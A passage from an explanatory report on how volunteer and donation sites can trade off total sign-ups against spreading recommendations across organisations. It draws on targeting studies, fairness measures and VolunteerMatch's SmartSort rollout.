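The site also has to adjust its recommendations as sign-ups come in. If it fixed the numbers in advance, giving A 160 recommendations, B 167 and so on, A would get more than eight volunteers in some weeks and fewer in others, and the site would average only about 39.5 useful sign-ups. The equal split would do slightly better, at about 40.5, because its organisations rarely reach their limit.

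In practice, extra volunteers seldom stop being useful at a fixed number. A ninth volunteer may still help a little. Economists describe this diminishing benefit with a concave value function, which rises more and more slowly. Donations probably lose their usefulness more gradually than volunteers do, because a charity can save money for later.

Spreading recommendations evenly can also waste responses, just as concentrating them can, because the usefulness of each additional volunteer can rise before it falls. If each organisation were a soup kitchen that needed six volunteers to open, five would be no use. Under the equal split, only two or three of the ten kitchens would open in an average week.

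A site could ask organisations how many volunteers they can use. It could also have them show what they value through their choices, as Feeding America does with a pseudomarket in which each food bank has a budget of artificial money to spend on donations. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an allocator can usually do better by also adjusting the supply to each group of recipients according to what that group values more than others do. In its model, however, the best allocation gives each group either some of every good or nothing at all, so measuring value instead of responses doesn't guarantee that everyone is served.

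### Ranking by need or by effect

If response is the wrong thing to rank by, a natural proposal is to rank by uplift for efficiency and by need for equity. The best evidence on this comes from social programmes in which the person who receives the help is also the one who benefits.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the two rules formally. Let *Y*(1) be a person's outcome with help, *Y*(0) the outcome without it, and *X* what the programme knows about the person. Need-based targeting ranks people by

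$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X],$$

starting with those who would do worst without help. Effect-based targeting ranks them by

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X],$$

starting with those whom help would benefit most. This is the same idea as uplift.

Need is easier to predict than the effect of help because a programme can learn it from existing records. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so estimating effects reliably usually takes an experiment. If the worst-off people also gain the most, targeting by need selects the same people as targeting by effect. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes that need-based rules can also be competitive with effect-based ones when there is too little data to estimate effects well.

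In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) compared the two rules using data from five randomised trials of grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery.

In most of the trials, people who were worse off seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain, and job training showed no such pattern. Need-based targeting tended to do better than choosing people at random, though not by a statistically clear margin in any trial. Effect-based targeting clearly beat need-based targeting only in the class-size trial. The other trials had too few people, or recorded too little about them, for a model to learn who would benefit.

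Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by letting it use people's actual outcomes. With this information, effect-based targeting did significantly better in all five trials. No real programme has these outcomes in advance, and because the same outcomes were used both to rank people and to measure the result, the improvement partly reflects chance as well as real effects. The simulation therefore shows roughly the most that better data could achieve.

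The same study estimated how strongly a policymaker would have to favour the worse off to prefer need-based targeting. Where effect-based targeting had an advantage, the policymaker would usually have to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. But when the model had only the information actually available in the trials, need-based targeting did at least as well in two of the five, even with everyone's gains weighted equally.

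### Reminders that missed the people who needed them

A need-based rule can fail to help the people it selects. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied text messages and emails that encouraged students at the City University of New York to renew their applications for financial aid. The experiment covered more than 53,000 students over two years. In 2017, it included 25,167 students at three community colleges, and a random half received the extra reminders. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

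The researchers used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students.

| Students reminded | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated by a simpler model | About 75% |

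A causal forest is a machine-learning method for finding how a treatment's effect differs between groups of similar people. The simpler model first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. With a factor of 1.35, a student's chance of applying would rise from 5% to 7%, from 50% to 57%, or from 95% to 96%, so students in the middle gain the most. The simpler model did better because the chance of applying was easy to predict, while effects on individual groups were hard to estimate even with 25,000 students.

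A college that reminded the students who seemed to need it most would have done worse than one that chose by lottery. A reminder that doesn't work gives the student nothing, so it's hard to say that the college would be sacrificing efficiency for equity. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge helps people who are already close to applying. People further from applying may need something else, such as help with the form.

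The United States has made a similar assumption about unemployment services. Its Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system predicts how long people will claim benefits, and requires those with the longest predicted claims to attend employment and training services. Black, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, evaluated the system experimentally and found no evidence that these claimants benefited more than others. Liu and colleagues note that the prediction model evaluated was an improvement on earlier ones in other states, but that its predicted claim lengths were generally unrelated to the programme's effect. Predicting need more accurately would therefore not have directed the services to the people who benefited most.

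The study also found that people tended to leave the benefit system when they learned that they would have to attend services, not when they received them. Shorter claims save public money but don't necessarily leave claimants better off, so how successful a programme appears depends on which outcome it counts.

Other evaluations don't measure an effect at all. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, used eviction records from St. Louis to compare two ways of targeting door-to-door outreach. Targeting individual high-risk properties reached considerably more of them than visiting whole neighbourhoods. But the study measured how many high-risk properties the outreach workers would visit, not how many evictions they would prevent. If visits help some households much more than others, a policy that reaches more high-risk properties could still prevent fewer evictions.

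Good estimates of effects help only if they are used. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which employment programme was likely to help each jobseeker most. According to Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. The same problem may arise at a charity whose staff choose whom to feature, though not on a website that ranks automatically.

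### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

The clearest conflict between need and effect comes from rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, analysed 4,749 eligible households from villages with and without the programme. They predicted how poor each household would be without the money and how much it would gain from it. They then compared the poorest half with the half that would gain most, two groups that partly overlap. (Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly.)

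Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the half with the largest gains. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the half with the largest gains than in the poorest half. There is therefore a substantial trade-off between reaching the poorest households and producing the largest gains.

Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were already better off per person and also gained more, although every household received the same amount. The researchers suggest that a household with more adults can more easily spare someone to try a risky but profitable venture.

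Haushofer and colleagues describe a planner's concern for the poor by analogy with attitudes to risk, using the certain sum a person would accept in place of a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Someone who cares only about the total would accept $50, while someone who cares more about the worst outcome would accept less. Judged by consumption, a planner would have to accept less than about $36 before preferring to target the poorest half of households over the half with the largest gains. Even a planner who would accept $33, if free to mix the two groups, would give between 41% and 64% of the transfers to households outside the poorest half, depending on the outcome measured. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), concludes that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

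This result is strong evidence against assuming that the poorest always benefit most, but it depends on the measure used. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the half with the largest gains. On total household food consumption, the half with the largest gains gained about twice as much as the poorest half. The researchers prefer total consumption because a fixed sum provides less per person in a large household. A charity that aims to prevent hunger might reasonably prefer the food security index.

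Haushofer and colleagues also warn that targeting by effect could deepen existing inequalities. Households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults tended to gain less from the money, and similar barriers may hold back other groups that face discrimination. The researchers suggest that such households may need longer support or help overcoming these barriers. They also suggest that one programme could target the households likely to gain most while another targets the poorest.

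Some people may object to the whole comparison because they believe that being badly off gives someone a claim to help even if others would gain more from it. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their analysis judges policies only by outcomes, so it cannot answer this objection. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to put the neediest first, but argue that officials should state those reasons openly instead of presenting the choice as efficient.

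### From people to organisations

These studies give a donation site good reason not to assume that the organisations with the fewest responses would gain most from recommendations, but they do not show which organisations would. People who were worse off seemed to gain more in most of Sharma and Wilder's trials, less in Kenya and New York, and about the same in the unemployment programme. There is no reason to expect charities to follow any one of these patterns.

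Organisations also compete for a limited number of recommendations, so helping one is likely to disadvantage another. The people in these studies mostly did not compete in this way. In Kenya, neighbours gained too, since the transfers also raised their spending, although the researchers found no strong evidence that some kinds of household gained predictably more than others from this spillover.

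A site also has less data on benefit than on response. It can measure the uplift in responses fairly well by randomising thousands of users, but the benefit of an extra volunteer varies between organisations, and a city might have only a hundred organisations. A sample of 25,000 students was barely large enough to show whom a reminder helps, so a hundred food pantries will be too few to show which kinds of pantry provide more meals when they gain a volunteer.

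Need also means something different for an organisation than for a household. An extra dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, which is the main reason for giving the poor household extra weight. That reason doesn't apply to a charity just because it is small. A small charity might run a sailing club for wealthy families, while a famous one feeds people who have nothing. A site that wants to target by need should therefore look at the people each organisation serves, not at its budget or number of followers.

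Like the students who were far from applying, some organisations may be unable to use the help on offer. A need-based rule would send more recommendations to the animal shelter from earlier because it has few confirmed volunteers, even though half of its sign-ups already lapse. A site could find out what helps such organisations by randomly giving some of them extra recommendations and others a tool that confirms volunteers by text message, then comparing how many volunteers turn up.

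## The trade-off between total response and spread, in formal terms

A site that wants to spread its recommendations needs to know how many responses it would lose. In the running example, many policies fall between giving everything to A, which produces 50 responses a week, and an equal split, which produces 41. Some of them reach fewer organisations than others that produce the same number of responses. The capped and mostly-A policies both produce 46, but only the capped policy leaves some organisations with no exposure.

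### The frontier and the price of fairness

A policy is on the *frontier* if the site cannot raise either efficiency or equity without lowering the other. To find the frontier, the site first has to choose a measure of equity. Suppose it uses the number of recommendations that the worst-off organisation gets. The cheapest way to guarantee everyone *r* recommendations is to reserve *r* for each of the organisations B to J and give the rest to A. Each recommendation that goes to B instead of A costs 0.002 expected responses, and each one that goes to J costs 0.018. Giving one more to all nine costs 0.09, so the highest total the site can expect is

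$$50 - 0.09\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 100.$$

This frontier is a straight line from 50 responses down to 41. Reserving 50 recommendations for each of the nine leaves 550 for A and produces 45.5 responses. The mostly-A policy is on the line, where *r* is about 44, and the capped policy is below it.

A policy can be on the frontier by one measure and below it by another. Suppose the site instead measures spread by the number of responses the worst-off organisation gets. Under an equal split, that organisation is J, with 3.2 responses. But the site could use 732 recommendations to get 3.2 responses for each of B to J and give the other 268 to A. This would raise the total from 41 to 42.2 without reducing that minimum.

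If an organisation counts as served once it has any exposure, the frontier is almost flat. Giving each of B to J one recommendation a week reduces the total response by only 0.09, and all ten organisations then count as served. J would get a response about once every 31 weeks.

These calculations assume that the site knows every response rate. Researchers have also measured a frontier from real responses to online advertisements for GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food aid.

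Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced a standard measure of the loss:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{highest possible total} - \text{total under the fairer policy}}{\text{highest possible total}}.$$

Reserving 50 recommendations for each of the nine lowers total response by 4.5/50 = 9% from its maximum. An equal split lowers it by 1 − 4.1/5.0 = 18%, which a site like this one can calculate by comparing its average response rate with its highest.

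The same researchers later defined a matching *price of efficiency*, the share of the highest achievable minimum that a policy gives up. In the running example, the highest achievable minimum is 4.0 responses, reached when all ten organisations get the same number of responses. Reserving 50 recommendations gives J 1.6 responses, so the price of efficiency is 60%. Splitting the recommendations equally lowers it to 20%.

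### One parameter for the dislike of inequality

A site on the frontier still has to choose a point on it. One common method is to maximise a welfare function that gives more weight to an extra response when the recipient has few. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, analyse the *α-fair* family of such functions,

$$W_\alpha = \sum_v \frac{Y_v^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_v \log Y_v,$$

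where *Y*ᵥ is the number of responses that recipient *v* can expect. This is the function behind the Atkinson index, with α in place of ε.

An extra response for a recipient that already has *Y* responses adds *Y*^(−α) to welfare. At α = 0, every response counts the same, so maximising welfare means maximising the total. At α = 1, an extra response counts ten times as much for a recipient that has one as for a recipient that has ten. At α = 2, it counts a hundred times as much. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off recipient matters, a criterion that economists call max-min fairness.

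In the running example, *Y*ᵥ = *w*ᵥ*n*ᵥ, the response rate multiplied by the number of recommendations. At the best allocation, one more recommendation must add the same welfare whichever organisation gets it. Otherwise the site could gain by moving a recommendation from one to another. For some constant λ, therefore,

$$w_v\,(w_v n_v)^{-\alpha} = \lambda \quad \text{for every } v, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n_v \propto w_v^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

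At α = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so recommendations are proportional to response rates. At α = 1, the exponent is 0 and every organisation gets the same number of recommendations. The site would not need predictions to follow this policy unless response rates differed between users. As α increases beyond 1, the exponent approaches −1. Organisations with low response rates get more recommendations than the others, and the numbers of responses approach equality.

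| Policy | Recommendations of A | Recommendations of J | Responses for J | Total responses | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| α = 0.1 | 332 | 6 | 0.2 | 46.4 | 7% |
| 50 reserved for each of B to J | 550 | 50 | 1.6 | 45.5 | 9% |
| α = 0.5 | 122 | 78 | 2.5 | 41.8 | 16% |
| α = 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 41.0 | 18% |
| Equal responses (α → ∞) | 80 | 126 | 4.0 | 40.2 | 20% |

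A small α does little for J. At α = 0.1, most of the recommendations that A loses go to its closest rivals, and B alone gets 230. At α = 0.2, the total is 44.0 and J gets 33 recommendations, both lower than when the site reserves 50 for each organisation. But organisations in the middle do better at α = 0.2, where F gets 81 recommendations. A site that mainly wants to protect the weakest organisations would do better to set a minimum.

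### Close scores and scores far apart

Most of the loss in the table occurs between α = 0 and α = 0.5, where the total falls by 8.2 responses. It falls by only another 1.6 between there and complete equality of responses. Because the response rates are close together, moving a recommendation from A to B reduces the total so little that even a slight dislike of inequality justifies moving hundreds of them. By α = 0.5, the allocation is already nearly even, so raising α further changes little.

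Now suppose that A still has a rate of 5.0% but the other nine organisations have rates of only 0.5%.

| α | Total with close rates | Total with rates far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| ∞ | 40.2 | 5.5 |

When rates are far apart, a slight dislike of inequality changes almost nothing. In theory, every organisation gets some exposure at any α above zero, but at α = 0.1 each of the nine would get about one recommendation every 19,000 years. A strong dislike of inequality greatly reduces total response, because each response for one of the nine takes 200 recommendations, which would have brought A ten responses. When rates are close, A loses only about 1.6 responses for each one J gains.

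The same value of α can therefore have very different effects on different sites. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a manager dividing resources among four parties will probably want either one of the two extremes or a value between about 0.5 and 2. They base this on the worst losses possible in any problem of that size. In the running example, nearly all the available compromises lie below 0.5, so a site that followed this advice would miss most of them.

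In the worst case, the price of fairness for ten recipients with the same best possible result is about 47% at α = 1 and 67% under max-min fairness. This limit rises towards 100% as the number of recipients grows, and it tends to be higher when their best possible results differ. The price is much lower in the running example because no organisation there needs far more recommendations per response than the others.

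Bertsimas and colleagues show that the price of fairness can come very close to these limits in ordinary computer networks. For example, suppose three network links in a row can each carry one unit of data. Three users each need a different link, and a fourth needs all three at once. Serving only the first three users delivers three units in total. Sharing each link equally gives all four users half a unit, or two units in total, so the price of fairness is 33%. The total falls because each unit the fourth user receives displaces three units for the others.

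They also applied the method to air traffic, using data on about 4,000 flights by four airlines. In bad weather, the United States aviation authority has to decide which flights to delay. The most efficient schedule cut total delay by roughly 10% compared with the existing rule, but some airlines gained nothing. Max-min fairness gave all four almost the same reduction, with a relatively small loss in the total reduction. This loss was much smaller than in the worst case, so a site should calculate the loss from its own data where it can.

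### When reducing inequality helps nobody

A lower inequality score does not always mean that anyone is better off. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with two possible allocations among three parties:

| | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| Second allocation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.727 | 1.727 | 0.11 |

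The second has the better Gini coefficient, although it has a lower total and leaves the worst-off party with less.

*Lorenz dominance* avoids this mistake by comparing running totals of outcomes, added up from the worst-off recipient to the best-off. These totals form a *generalised Lorenz curve*. In the example, they are 0.50, 1.00 and 1.87 for the first allocation and 0.45, 1.00 and 1.727 for the second. The first allocation dominates the second because its running total is never lower and is sometimes higher. Anyone who prefers more to less, and who cares at least as much about a gain to someone worse off as about an equal gain to someone better off, should prefer the first allocation or be indifferent.

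Often neither allocation dominates. The capped policy gives nothing to five organisations, so its running total starts below the mostly-A policy's. By the seventh organisation, the capped policy's total has reached 17.2 responses, compared with 11.8 for the mostly-A policy. Because the curves cross, the choice depends on how much weight the site gives to the worst-off, which is why the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index ranked these policies in opposite orders.

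Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to recommenders in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*. They call a ranking fair if no other ranking improves the curve for one side, users or recipients, without worsening it for the other. Maximising a weighted sum of α-fair functions for users and recipients always produces a fair ranking if both sides have positive weight and both values of α are above zero.

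Some popular fairness rules lack this guarantee. One makes a recipient's exposure proportional to its quality, much as Singh and Joachims proposed for relevance. Do and colleagues prove that this rule can lower users' total benefit and make exposure more unequal than their method would. They found an example in listening data from 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm, where one of their rankings was better for both users and artists than the proportional rule.

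Forcing equal outcomes can be even worse on *reciprocal* sites, where users are recommended to each other, as in dating. If a dating site has one member whom nobody would ever match with, the only way to give everyone the same number of matches is to give everyone none. Do and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in some cases, pushing for equal outcomes leaves every member worse off than their method would, including the worst-off member.

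Equalising exposure on an ordinary site is less risky for recipients, because total exposure is fixed and any exposure one recipient loses goes to another. Users may still be worse off, because their recommendations suit them less. On reciprocal sites, Do and colleagues found that equalising exposure could substantially reduce total benefit while also worsening the Lorenz curve.

Helping the worst-off can greatly reduce the total benefit even without such waste. In a simulation with 13,000 Twitter users, Do and colleagues recommended people who might follow each other. Raising α from 0 to 6 increased the combined benefit of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but cut the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400.

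### Varied tastes and long lists

So far, every user in the running example has had the same response rates. When tastes vary, a site can often serve more recipients with little loss of total response by showing each one to the users who like it. Greenwood and colleagues call this "free" fairness. In their simplest example, half of the users strongly prefer one item and the other half strongly prefer another. Recommending each user's favourite is then best for users and treats the two items equally. If all users prefer the same item, each recommendation of the other lowers total response.

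The earlier site with animal lovers and arts lovers falls between these cases. The cat rescue and the youth theatre each have their own supporters, but the food bank comes second for everyone. Under Greenwood and colleagues' strictest standard, which makes the lowest *I*ᵥ as high as possible, the site would give the food bank about 462 of the 1,000 recommendations and split the rest between the other two. Expected responses would fall by 8%, from 60 to 55.4. If all 1,000 users were animal lovers, the same standard would give each organisation a third of the recommendations, and expected responses would fall by 33%, from 60 to 40.

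Greenwood and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two groups of users with opposite preferences. They measure the trade-off by how much the worst-off user loses. This loss is smallest when the groups are the same size and grows as one group comes to dominate. Their trial recommender for research papers showed the same pattern, with a steeper trade-off among readers with similar interests. Their model assumes that users and recipients benefit equally from a response, and they expect a larger loss when the two sides want different things.

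The trade-off also depends on how many recommendations each user receives. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, tested minimum exposure on films from MovieLens, products from Amazon and a simulated market. They calculated the highest minimum exposure that the site could guarantee to every item, then required different shares of it. Requiring the full amount barely reduced users' average benefit when each user received one recommendation, but reduced it by 15–25% when each received ten.

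MovieLens is a weak test of the single-item case. With 943 users and 1,680 films, one recommendation per user cannot reach every film, so the highest guaranteed minimum is zero and the rule has no effect. The Amazon data provide a stronger test because they contain 10,000 users and 10,000 products, so meeting the full requirement means matching every product with a different user. Doing this reduced total response only slightly, which suggests that tastes varied enough for almost every product to suit someone.

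Seputis and colleagues explain that users' lower slots already hold weaker matches, so the losses from redistribution add up as lists get longer. Longer lists also raise the number of users each product must reach. At ten recommendations per user, each Amazon product must reach ten users instead of one, and a product with narrow appeal may not have ten good matches. A site with long lists could avoid much of the loss by requiring each organisation to reach only a few users. It could put those recommendations in the lower slots, although people would pay less attention to them there. The study treats all slots as equally visible, so it does not measure the effect of this lower attention.

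Moderate requirements sometimes helped the simulated sellers. When stock was limited, requiring about 30–60% of the highest minimum often increased the share of items sold, because popular items would otherwise sell out. The simulated value of sales also rose, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the researchers had assigned higher values to less popular items.

### Who bears the cost when estimates are poor

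A site can underestimate how many responses it gives up if it has more data on some users than on others. Suppose that the site with animal lovers and arts lovers adds a legal advice clinic to which 2% of all users respond. Showing a known animal lover the clinic instead of the cat rescue lowers the chance of a response by 4 points. For a new user, the site can only estimate the average of 3.5% for both the cat rescue and the theatre. If it compares the clinic only with these two, showing the clinic appears to lower the chance by just 1.5 points. The site will therefore tend to show the clinic to new users, even though the drop is still 4 points for a new user who loves animals.

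Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a policy with strict fairness for items gives users with uncertain preferences the items that people like least overall. This can happen even if the policy also tries to protect the worst-off user, because that protection relies on the same poor estimates. In their trial recommender, readers it had little data on got much worse recommendations, but fairness for papers did not make this worse on average. The risk justifies checking a site's results for new users separately, but there is no reason to assume that every fairness rule will harm them.

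### When sharing wastes less, and when it wastes more

Sometimes greater equity raises the total. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations*, model people who pass spare job opportunities to their contacts. People who start with more opportunities may prefer to connect with each other, but their contacts then often have an opportunity already, and the spare one goes unused. If the initial gap is large enough, recommending connections between the two groups both reduces inequality and raises the total benefit. The reason is much the same as in the example of organisations that could each use only eight volunteers. The result is theoretical and assumes that all opportunities are equally valuable to everyone.

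Capacity limits can also work against equity. *On the Equity-Efficiency Trade-off in Food-Bank Network Operations* (Firouz, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers a food bank that divides donations among local agencies. It defines perfect equity as giving every agency the same *fill-rate*, the share of its demand that it receives. In one example, the food bank has 5 units of food for two agencies with demands of 4 and 8 units and capacities of 1 and 5. The first can meet at most 25% of its demand, so an equal fill-rate allows the second only 2 units. The remaining 2 units go to waste, although the second agency could have used them. This is a bad policy by the standard of Lorenz dominance, because it withholds food from one agency without helping the other.

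Changing the capacities shows how the price can move in either direction:

| Capacity of first agency | Capacity of second agency | Most food the agencies can receive | Food they receive at equal fill-rates | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Extra capacity at the second agency raises the price of equity from zero to 40%, because the agency could now take more food but the equity requirement limits how much it receives. Extra capacity at the first agency brings the price back to zero.

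Firouz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model, based on 2020 data for 34 agencies in North Carolina and about 2.8 million pounds of food. They defined equity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the fill-rates, and measured the *price of equity* as the efficiency lost for each unit of equity gained. As average capacity rose, this price fell to a minimum and then rose again. They attribute this to agencies with more capacity being able to take more food, which makes a fixed supply scarcer relative to what they can use. More donated food always lowered the price, but by less with each addition.

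They conclude that society should put reducing poverty ahead of expanding food agencies. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a model that varied the agencies' average capacity and left out cases where equal fill-rates would use all the food. The two-agency example suggests the more specific approach of expanding the agencies with the least capacity relative to their demand. On a volunteering site, that would mean helping the animal shelter confirm its volunteers before helping organisations that already answer every message.

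## Allocation rules that serve more recipients, and how they did in use

To find its efficiency-equity frontier, a site needs a response rate for every organisation, but it has the least data on the smallest ones. Platforms have tried simpler rules that need less information, such as moving an organisation down the list after each sign-up or limiting how many people the site sends to the same organisation. Some of these rules have run on live platforms, while others have worked only in simulations.

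### A penalty after each sign-up

VolunteerMatch used to show volunteers the openings near their zip code, sorted by distance and by how recently the organisation had posted them. Everyone in the same zip code saw the same order, so sign-ups were concentrated on the openings at the top. Daniela Saban, one of the researchers who redesigned the ranking, told Stanford University that if an opening needs one volunteer and gets 50 sign-ups, 49 people will be disappointed. They may also be less likely to apply for anything else.

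The new ranking moves an opening down the list each time someone signs up for it. In the model behind it, which *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* sets out, each opening *i* has an equity threshold *m*ᵢ, the number of sign-ups that count in full. Every sign-up beyond the threshold counts only γ, a number between 0 and 1. If *Z*ᵢ is the number of sign-ups for opening *i*, the site tries to maximise

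$$\sum_i \big[\min(Z_i, m_i) + \gamma \max(0,\, Z_i - m_i)\big].$$

With a threshold of one and γ = 0, this is coverage, because only the first sign-up for each opening counts. At γ = 1, it is the total number of sign-ups. At γ = 0.5, an opening with five sign-ups contributes 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The site has to rank openings for each volunteer without information about who will come next, which limits how well any rule can do. Suppose two openings each need one volunteer. The first visitor would accept either, but the second will accept only one, and the site has no way to predict which. If the site steers the first visitor to the opening that the second would reject, both openings get a volunteer and the score is 2. Otherwise, both visitors sign up for the same opening and the score is 1 + γ. At γ = 0, the average is 1.5, or 75% of the score possible if the second visitor's choice were known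 in advance.

With more openings, and visitors who accept fewer and fewer of them, the share that even the best rule can guarantee falls towards

$$\frac{e - 1 + \gamma}{e}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

The limit is 63% at γ = 0, 82% at γ = 0.5 and 100% at γ = 1. A rule that lowers an opening's score as it fills can reach this limit when every opening needs many volunteers, but its guarantee is weaker when openings need as few as one. Lowering the score spreads early volunteers across openings, which makes it less likely that the only opening a later volunteer wants is already full.

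VolunteerMatch's version, called SmartSort, is simple enough to write in one line:

$$\text{score} = \text{appeal} \times \frac{1 - e^{-1 + Z/12}}{1 - e^{-1}}.$$

Here *Z* is the number of sign-ups in the past seven days, and appeal is a number up to 10 that depends on how close the opening is and how recently the organisation posted it. An opening with an appeal of 10 has a score of 9.5 after one sign-up, 8.9 after two and zero after twelve. The formula does not use the page's text or the organisation's past popularity, so a charity with a two-sentence description starts with the same score as a famous one nearby.

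The researchers chose the 12 partly by comparing two parts of Dallas. VolunteerMatch shows 25 openings on a page, and without penalties the 25th-best scored 9.81 on average for someone searching from the city centre but 9.33 for someone on the outskirts. An opening that drops from 10 to 9.5 therefore leaves the first page in the centre, where another with a score of about 9.9 can replace it. On the outskirts, where good alternatives are scarce, it stays on the first page. Replacing the 12 with a 5 would lower that opening's score to 8.7, and one six miles away might take its place. In simulations based on Dallas data, the milder penalty reduced sign-ups by less than 1%, or by less than 5% when the appeal scores were wrong by up to half.

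A penalty does not guarantee anyone exposure. Suppose the site in the running example applied the same penalty to its response rates and reset the counts every Monday. A's score would fall from 5.0 to 4.7 after one sign-up, and B, with 4.8, would move to the top. J, with 3.2, would not be recommended until every other organisation had fallen below it, which would take about 930 of the week's 1,000 recommendations on average. In roughly three weeks out of ten, J would not be recommended at all.

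The site would get about 43 sign-ups a week, fewer than the 45.5 it could expect if it reserved 50 recommendations for each of B to J. With the harsher penalty, J's turn would come after about 440 recommendations, but the site would lose more sign-ups. A site that wants to protect its weakest organisations therefore has to set the penalty according to the gaps between its own scores.

### Testing SmartSort region by region

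VolunteerMatch switched Dallas–Fort Worth to SmartSort in May 2022 and kept the old ranking in Houston. It then introduced SmartSort across Southern California in three stages between November 2022 and January 2023, and the researchers used San Francisco and San Jose for comparison. Testing whole regions avoids much of the interference that affects A/B tests. The figures are weekly averages for the ten weeks before the change and the ten weeks after.

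| Region | Sign-ups | Change | Openings with at least one sign-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Fort Worth (SmartSort) | 262 → 309 | +18.0% | 183 → 222 | +21.5% |
| Houston | 151 → 180 | +19.0% | 118 → 133 | +12.3% |
| Southern California (SmartSort) | 1,259 → 1,504 | +19.5% | 851 → 1,035 | +21.6% |
| San Francisco and San Jose | 545 → 656 | +20.4% | 359 → 404 | +12.7% |

Volunteering rose in all four regions, so a before-and-after comparison would include seasonal growth in SmartSort's apparent effect. A *difference-in-differences* analysis subtracts the change in the comparison region. In both tests, coverage grew by about 9 percentage points more with SmartSort than without it, while total sign-ups grew by nearly the same amount. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* estimates from a fuller statistical analysis that SmartSort raised coverage by 8%, with no significant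 fall in total sign-ups.

The subtraction is valid only if coverage in Dallas would have changed as much as it did in Houston without SmartSort, which nobody can observe. The researchers compared trends in the ten weeks before the switch and found signs that coverage was already growing slightly faster in Dallas. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and ten weeks of data are too few to dismiss it. The California test makes this less worrying, because a similar coincidence would need to have happened in another state at another time of year.

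The finding of no significant fall in sign-ups also does not rule out a sizeable one. In California, the best estimate is that SmartSort reduced sign-ups by 1%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 14%. A site that cares about efficiency could reasonably want a longer test before concluding that the extra coverage did not reduce sign-ups.

The coverage estimates have wide margins too. In both tests, the gain is statistically significant only when the researchers adjust for the number of weekly sign-ups. This adjustment is reasonable if SmartSort did not itself change that number, and the estimates suggest it did not. The firmest conclusion is therefore that SmartSort spread a given number of sign-ups over more openings. The data on individual sign-ups support this. In Dallas, the share of sign-ups going to openings that had received none the previous week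 rose by an estimated 7.6 percentage points, from 56%.

SmartSort took most of the sign-ups it redistributed from busy openings. In Southern California, the number of openings with three or more sign-ups a week grew by 7%, compared with 43% around San Francisco. Because SmartSort penalises both at the same rate, a food bank that needs ten volunteers might lose a lot, while an organisation that needs only one loses nothing when the second and third go elsewhere.

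The gains in Dallas also seemed larger in densely populated areas, where coverage grew by 13 percentage points more than in similar parts of Houston. In less dense areas, coverage grew by only 4 points more than in Houston, and sign-ups grew by 4 points less. The gap between dense and less dense areas was not statistically significant, but it fits the reasoning behind the penalty, which does little harm when the next opening on the list is almost as good. Rural organisations may therefore gain less from this rule than urban ones.

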